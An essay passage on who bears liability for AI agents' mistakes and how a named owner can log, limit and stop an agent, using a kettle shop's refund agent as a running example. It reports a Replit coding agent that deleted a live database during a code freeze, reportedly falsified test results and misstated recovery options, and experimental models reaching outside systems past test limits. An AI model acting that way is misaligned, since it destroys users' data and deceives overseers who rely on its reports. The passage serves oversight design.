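The fraud exception matters less than it appears to, because it is attached to the category for credit scoring, and an agent that only holds a suspicious card payment isn't assessing credit anyway. The exception also doesn't cover fraud detection by the state. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives a system that flags benefit applications for investigation as an example of high-risk AI, even if a person decides whether the claim is false. A European version of Michigan's MiDAS would therefore have to meet the high-risk rules, while a bank's system that wrongly froze as many accounts might not. *Essential Services* also excludes software that handles health insurance claims, although it acknowledges that the software's results may affect what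 a customer gets from the policy.

The chemical plant's pump would probably also fall outside the list of critical infrastructure, which covers road traffic, digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A waterworks is on the list, but an agent there is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component. Under the Omnibus, software used solely for tasks such as optimising performance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that schedules repairs to save money could therefore still be high-risk if a missed repair might contaminate the water.

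A company can't avoid the rules for high-risk AI just by adding a person who clicks "approve". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a system's purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and that human involvement doesn't change that purpose. The draft also treats linked agents as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring agent into parts that look harmless on their own.

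The kettle shop could become a provider by accident. If it uses a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, it gives the assistant a high-risk purpose and takes on a provider's heavier duties. Under the Omnibus, the assistant's original maker doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. The shop should check the vendor's terms before anyone in human resources tries this.

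A deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act gives a rejected applicant no compensation.

### What a defective agent must damage

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive provides compensation for only some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it once the person shows that it is likely. The court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

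The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. Only individuals can claim. If a defective maintenance agent postpones a pump repair and the pump injures a worker, she may have a claim against the company that made the agent. The plant's operator can't use the directive to recover the cost of the pump or lost production.

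The directive also doesn't cover most of the harm in the other four settings, including discrimination in hiring and purely financial losses from a high price or a blocked payment.

Even an injury claim could be difficult for the customer who got a shock from his kettle after the shop's agent told him it was safe. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the agent's maker might argue that its software worked and only its advice was wrong. The customer has a simpler claim against the shop for careless advice, and the kettle's manufacturer may also be liable for the fault.

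### Who pays under the vendor's contract

When the shop has to pay a customer, it may try to recover the money from the vendor, and their contract usually determines how much it can get. Software vendors commonly disclaim any promise that the output is correct, exclude lost profits and cap their total liability. They may agree to an indemnity, a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders, but vendors of AI models often offer it only for copyright claims.

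Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, cites an insurance industry report that found standard contracts cap the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. A blog's summary isn't strong evidence, but caps of that size have long been common in business software. Suppose the shop pays $2,000 a month for its refund agent, and a faulty update makes the agent send 5,000 customers $60 refunds they weren't owed. The shop loses $300,000 but can recover at most $24,000 under the cap, even if the vendor is plainly at fault.

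The cap doesn't affect the shop's customers, who never signed the contract. In Europe, the maker of a defective product can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. American courts may let outsiders sue the vendor too, as in the Workday case.

A small shop has little power to negotiate, but it can look for a vendor that offers a higher liability cap for errors the vendor causes, warns customers before changing the model and provides logs after an incident. The vendor can reasonably refuse to pay for mistakes caused by the shop's instructions, so the contract should specify how the two companies will establish what went wrong. If the vendor won't accept much liability, the shop can lower the agent's permission limits until it can afford the worst likely mistake.

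### A law that names the manager

Most of these rules hold a company responsible without specifying which manager must answer for it. British financial regulation holds both the firm and named managers responsible. Its Senior Managers regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most financial firms by the end of 2019. Regulators must approve a firm's top managers before they take up their posts, and the firm must submit a written statement of each one's responsibilities.

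If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, a regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that the manager didn't take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. An earlier version of the rule would have made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016.

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on assurances from the supplier, a company in the same banking group, without making sure that TSB checked them properly. A manager who accepts a vendor's word that its fraud agent works could face the same criticism.

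Fines like Abarca's have been rare, so the threat of one may not be a strong deterrent. The written statement probably has more effect, because a firm has to decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The kettle shop could write a one-page statement for its refund agent too.

British regulators say the regime already covers AI. In 2024 the FCA said no senior manager role is specific to AI. The heads of operations and risk are usually responsible for technology, and other senior managers answer for AI used in their areas. The regulators had asked in 2022 whether to create a dedicated role, and most firms that replied thought the existing ones were enough.

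The firms may be right, since a separate head of AI would let the head of fraud blame someone else. But managers still need to know what counts as reasonable steps when nobody can fully predict what an agent will do. In January 2026, a House of Commons committee asked the FCA to publish guidance on this by the end of the year.

### Is existing law enough?

Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because a company is liable for inaccurate text by writers it hires and shouldn't escape liability by using software instead. According to PYMNTS, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether a company authorised what its agent did, but warns that this stretches laws written for other situations.

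Customers cannot sue an algorithm, but they can sue the company that uses it, as Moffatt did without a lawyer. Those who want new rules sometimes oversimplify the problem. Collard (2026), for example, warns in *AI acts like an employee* of an "accountability gap" because nobody can sue an algorithm.

Proving fault is the harder problem. In many countries, an employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work. If a shop clerk misreads the refund policy, a court can compare her with a careful clerk. An AI agent can't be careless in the legal sense, so the customer may have to show that the shop chose, tested or supervised it badly. Suppose the shop tested its agent on 10,000 conversations and found almost no errors. A customer who loses $500 to one of those rare errors may get nothing under a test of reasonable care, although he would probably have won if a clerk had made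 the same mistake.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people harmed by AI prove their claims. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The revised product liability rules include similar help with evidence, but only for the kinds of damage they cover and usually only against manufacturers.

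Other people would have no practical remedy even if fault were easier to prove. Shoppers who overpay because two pricing agents independently keep prices high have usually suffered no legal wrong. The café that an agent told the sales team to ignore had no right to a phone call. An applicant whom an agent unfairly ranked 200th may have a discrimination claim but no evidence of what happened. A customer who wrongly lost $60 won't hire a lawyer to recover it.

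A modest reform would judge an agent's action as if an employee had taken it, and require the company to produce the agent's records. If an agent misread a shop's refund policy, the shop would pay whenever it would have paid for a clerk's same mistake, however carefully it had tested the software. Companies choose to use agents and can limit what they do, which is a reason to hold them liable even if they object that the errors were unpredictable.

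## What must an owner be able to see, limit and stop?

If a shop has to pay for its agent's mistakes, somebody at the shop needs to be able to prevent them. A manager can type "head of customer service" into a box marked "owner" without changing how the agent works. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which proposes a scheme for managing the identities of AI systems, calls for every agent to have a human owner who is accountable in practice and not only on paper.

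A company can test whether an owner controls an agent by asking, without warning, what the agent did yesterday, how much money it could lose by tomorrow and how to stop it now. The owner fails the test if they have to phone the vendor for the answers.

### Whose name is on the refund

Letting an agent use an employee's login is the quickest way to set it up, but the records then don't separate the agent's actions from the employee's. Suppose the kettle shop's refund agent uses a clerk's account, and the payment records show that she sent 300 refunds on a Sunday when she wasn't working. If some were wrong, the shop might discipline her for the agent's mistakes. A dishonest clerk might also blame the agent for her own thefts. And the shop can't block the agent's access without locking the clerk out.

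*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often record an agent's action as if the user had taken it. It proposes a credential that identifies both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it.

The shop may run 20 copies of the agent at once, so each copy needs its own identifier, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. If a customer's message has manipulated one copy, the owner can use the identifier to find that copy's other conversations and stop it while the other 19 keep running.

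The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says it is too early to judge whether identity schemes for agents will work on a large scale. This uncertainty is a serious problem for agents that deal with other companies, but it matters less within a single company, which can already give its agent a separate account.

### Records the agent can't change

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an events company for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build software and had ordered a code freeze, meaning that it should change nothing. According to ABA Banking Journal (2025), the agent also reportedly invented 4,000 users and falsified test results. The magazine describes this as an attempt by the agent to hide what it had done, though language models also make things up without any such purpose. The agent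 told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and succeeded.

An owner who relies on an agent's account of an incident may therefore make the damage worse. The payment system should record each refund itself, and the agent should not have permission to edit or delete the record. Each record should include the data the agent received, the action it requested, the system's response and the name of anyone who approved it. The shop can keep the agent's explanation too, but only as a clue to what happened.

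The record should also include refused requests. If an agent tries 30 times to send a $600 refund and is refused each time, the shop loses no money, but the owner needs to know why the agent kept trying.

### Limits on size, total and speed

Lemkin's code freeze failed because it was only an instruction, and the database still accepted the agent's commands. A database that rejected deletions from the agent's account would have prevented the loss. Replit later announced that it would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

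An agent can also do a lot of damage through repeated small actions, as the kettle shop's price cuts showed, so the owner needs limits on the total and on the speed as well as on each action. IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, limits its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources gives the agent a credential valid only for that month. The credential caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the credential's terms.

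If salaries come to $200,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can't pay out more than $210,000. It could still pay one employee $10,000 too much, so the company also needs a limit for each person. IMDA's account comes from Terminal 3, which sells privacy technology, and includes no figures on how many errors these controls have stopped.

### Stopping the agent and doing its work

Suppose the refund agent starts making mistakes at 3 a.m., and the only employee with the password to switch it off is asleep. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, IMDA warns against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. A shop whose agent answers customers all night can't follow that advice without paying someone to watch the agent, so the shop should at least have someone on call who can stop it.

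An agent may not follow an instruction to stop, so the owner needs a control outside the agent that cancels its credentials and makes the payment system refuse any further requests from it. The control should also cancel queued refunds and stop any other agents or scheduled tasks that the agent started. IMDA similarly recommends that the system refuse an action by default if the person who must approve it is unreachable.

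People will hesitate to use the control if it leaves customers with nobody to talk to. Suppose the agent handles 400 conversations a day, and a clerk needs ten minutes for each. The shop's two clerks can handle only 96 in an eight-hour day, so the owner has to decide in advance which customers they will help first, such as anyone reporting a dangerous kettle, and which staff from other departments will join them.

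IMDA also warns that employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over. The owner can check for this before an emergency by switching the agent off for a quiet afternoon every few months and seeing whether staff can still do tasks such as issuing refunds by hand.

### When the owner leaves

If the head of customer service resigns, the agent may stop working on her last day because its permissions depend on her account. Otherwise, it may keep running for months under an owner who has left the company.

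*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on. It also recommends that companies decide whether an agent that keeps running after the session in which somebody authorised it should keep its credentials or need new authorisation. New authorisation is safer when an owner leaves. The agent's permissions should expire on a fixed date unless the new owner accepts them in writing, and a named deputy should take over if the owner's post is empty.

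The new owner needs to know why each limit exists. A daily limit of $6,000 looks arbitrary to someone who wasn't there when the agent overspent, and they might well raise it if they are under pressure to answer customers faster. The handover should also include recent mistakes, unresolved complaints and the result of the last practice shutdown.

### A weekend of $60 refunds

The kettle shop's policy is to refund lost parcels without waiting for a complaint. At 6 p.m. one Friday, a delivery company changes its label for parcels left with a neighbour, in both old and new records. The agent misreads the new label as "lost" and starts refunding customers who have their kettles, at 40 an hour. Each refund is $60, under the agent's $100 limit.

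If that is the only limit, the agent will have sent 2,480 wrong refunds totaling $148,800 by 8 a.m. on Monday. Overpaid customers rarely complain, so the finance department might be the first to notice.

The agent sends about 50 refunds on an ordinary day, worth $3,000 in total, and the owner has set a daily limit of $6,000. By 6 p.m. on Friday it has sent $2,400, so it can send only 60 more refunds, costing $3,600, before it reaches the limit at 7:30 p.m. The payment system then suspends the agent's refunds and calls the duty manager. The suspension must last until a person lifts it. If the limit reset each midnight and refunds resumed, the loss would reach $21,600 by Monday morning.

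The duty manager sees in the log that the last 60 refunds all have the same delivery label. She keeps refunds switched off and has a clerk handle urgent claims by hand. She can do this without the owner's permission, because she might not be able to reach the owner on a Friday night. On Saturday, the owner has the agent's instructions corrected, tests them on last month's deliveries and lets refunds restart with a lower daily limit.

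The alarm might instead have come from 100 honest claims for a batch of broken kettles. A few honest customers would have waited an hour for their money, but the duty manager could raise the limit for one evening, and the system would record her name and reason.

The shop bears the loss at first. In many countries it can ask customers to return money it paid them by mistake, although a customer who spent the money in good faith may have a defence. Pursuing 60 customers for $60 each would annoy people who did nothing wrong, so the owner may reasonably write off the $3,600. The shop would probably try to recover a loss of $148,800. The vendor is unlikely to pay, because the delivery company changed the label and the shop chose to refund lost parcels automatically. The shop should charge the loss to the customer service budget, which gives the owner a reason to prevent another one. It shouldn't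 take the money from the duty manager's wages.

A daily limit won't catch a fault that loses a little money each day. If the agent sends five wrong refunds a day as well as the usual 50, the mistakes cost the shop $109,500 a year, but total refunds stay well below $6,000 a day. If a clerk investigates 20 of the day's 55 refunds at random, she has about a 91% chance of picking at least one wrong refund on the first day, though she still has to recognise it.

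### What American banks did

Several large and mid-sized American banks were tightening controls on their AI agents by late November 2026, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They were reacting to incidents earlier that year in which experimental OpenAI models got past the limits on their tests and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

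US banks are restricting AI agents' credentials, separating agents from critical systems, limiting how long they can keep working, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, the Reuters report carried by Hindustan Times, adds that banks are limiting how much work an agent can do and studying how to detect one that uses an employee's credentials. Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent and identify any processes it had created. Some are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

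Some of these practices were already in use in June 2025, when PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reported that agents at the bank BNY did not have broad access to company information. One agent wrote fixes for security weaknesses but needed a human manager to approve them.

The changes cover most of what an owner needs, but nearly all the evidence comes from unnamed people, and several details come from only one of them. Reuters doesn't identify which banks made which changes, and a bank reviewing its kill switches may not have one that works. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind. One source said banks now treat agents more like employees, but Reuters doesn't mention whether the banks have named a manager for each agent, as they would for an employee.

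### What official guidance recommends

IMDA's framework has the most practical detail. It recommends a separate identity for each agent, limits that the system enforces, logs that preserve failures and a central list of every agent with its permissions. It is weaker on ownership because it lets a company tie an agent's identity to a department or another agent rather than a person. If the identity is tied to a department, a customer who is refused a refund has no named person to ask why, and if it is tied to another agent, the company still has to establish who is accountable for that agent.

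In a better example, a case study from the same document, the consultancy PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" for an application that drafts sections of internal reports. Other teams assess its risks, build it and monitor it, but the owner remains accountable for using it responsibly and making sure people oversee it. The application only writes drafts, though, so its owner has a much easier job than the owner of an agent that sends money.

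The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is still deciding what to recommend. In February 2026, it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST (2026) asked the public how agents differ from other software and which standards companies already use. NIST plans to adapt existing standards for logins and permissions, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Records would trace each action to the agent and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

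The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a talk that November. Even a complete NIST standard might not identify the right person, because whoever grants an agent its permissions may be an engineer with no say over the refund policy. The shop itself would still have to name the head of customer service as the agent's owner.

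### How many companies have an owner

Good figures on how many companies have named an owner for each agent are hard to find. McKinsey, which sells advice on AI and so has an interest in the subject, surveyed 1,491 people about AI in July 2024. Among those whose organisations used AI, 28% said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17% said the board was. On average, two leaders shared the job. The survey was about AI in general, and a chief executive who oversees all of a company's AI is unlikely to be the person who stops refunds on a Friday night.

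American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests that at many banks, even a named owner would have trouble stopping an agent. The 72% figure is self-reported by bankers and covers AI models in general, not just agents. A bank without a formal kill switch may still be able to cut off an agent's access, but its staff would have to work out how during the incident.

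### New management or old?

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, produced with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), asked a panel of AI experts whether holding agents accountable "requires new management approaches"; 69% agreed and 25% disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, and its answers are separate from the same project's global survey of executives, which received 1,221 responses in spring 2025.

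Those who agreed mostly pointed to speed and unpredictability. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered Bank argued that management designed for the pace of human work will miss changes in what an agent does. Jai Ganesh of the technology company Harman said agents need defined roles, limits on data and rules for when to ask for help. Employees have such limits too, but managers often leave them unstated and rely on employees' judgment.

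On the other side, Ben Dias of the airline group IAG pointed out that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict. Amit Shah of the software company Instalily noted that societies already govern fast, complex systems such as aviation and nuclear power. He says governance starts with naming an accountable person, not with a framework, and he suspects that companies call for new models to avoid naming anyone.

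Shah is right that a company shouldn't wait for a new theory of management before it names an owner. British financial firms already have to name the senior managers responsible for each area. But Ganesh identifies a difference between agents and employees. A clerk who had refunded 40 lost parcels in an hour would probably ask a colleague whether something was wrong. An agent might not, so somebody has to decide in advance that 40 is too many and set that limit in the payment system. Managers who delegate to agents therefore have to write down much more of what they used to leave to common sense.

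### Business, technology or risk

The owner could come from the department that uses the agent, the technology team that runs it or the risk team that checks it. The technology team can shut the agent down fastest, but may not know whether a refund was justified. The risk team is more independent, but would be checking its own work if it ran the refund process. The head of customer service is usually the best choice, because that person knows the policy and can move staff to the phones when the agent stops. But a manager with a target for fast replies may be slow to stop an agent that meets it.

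The shop can reduce that conflict by making it easier to stop the agent than to restart it. The duty manager, the technology team and the risk team should each be able to suspend refunds without asking the owner. After a serious error, the owner should need the risk team's agreement to restart refunds.

The owner should be in charge of the whole refund process, including any other agents involved. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue-protection agent that blocks large ones. If the two agents have different owners, each owner can claim their agent did its job even though the customer gets no refund.

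An owner can't review thousands of fast actions as they happen, but can answer for how fast the agent is allowed to act. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US agency that insures bank deposits, told American Banker that an agent could make a thousand more mistakes within 20 seconds of its first. If an agent wrongly issued $60 refunds at that speed, an owner who needed one minute to react would be too late to stop 3,000 of them, worth $180,000. If the payment system accepted only one refund a minute, the same delay would cost $60.

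Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, divides the work of its computer-support agent in a similar way. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer checks some of them every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%, and it doesn't touch the remaining 10%, such as security changes. An owner could defend most of that division, but should have to explain why the agent handles requests for access automatically. Dayos allows this because it considers those requests fully reversible. But if the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person may read them before the company withdraws the access.

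*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that companies can assign accountability in advance to several roles, such as the people who approve actions or maintain particular controls. This is useful as long as one person answers for the whole arrangement. The finance team can answer for a daily limit that failed, but the head of customer service must explain why the agent was allowed to send refunds all weekend. The head of customer service should refuse to be the agent's owner if the shop won't let them slow it down.
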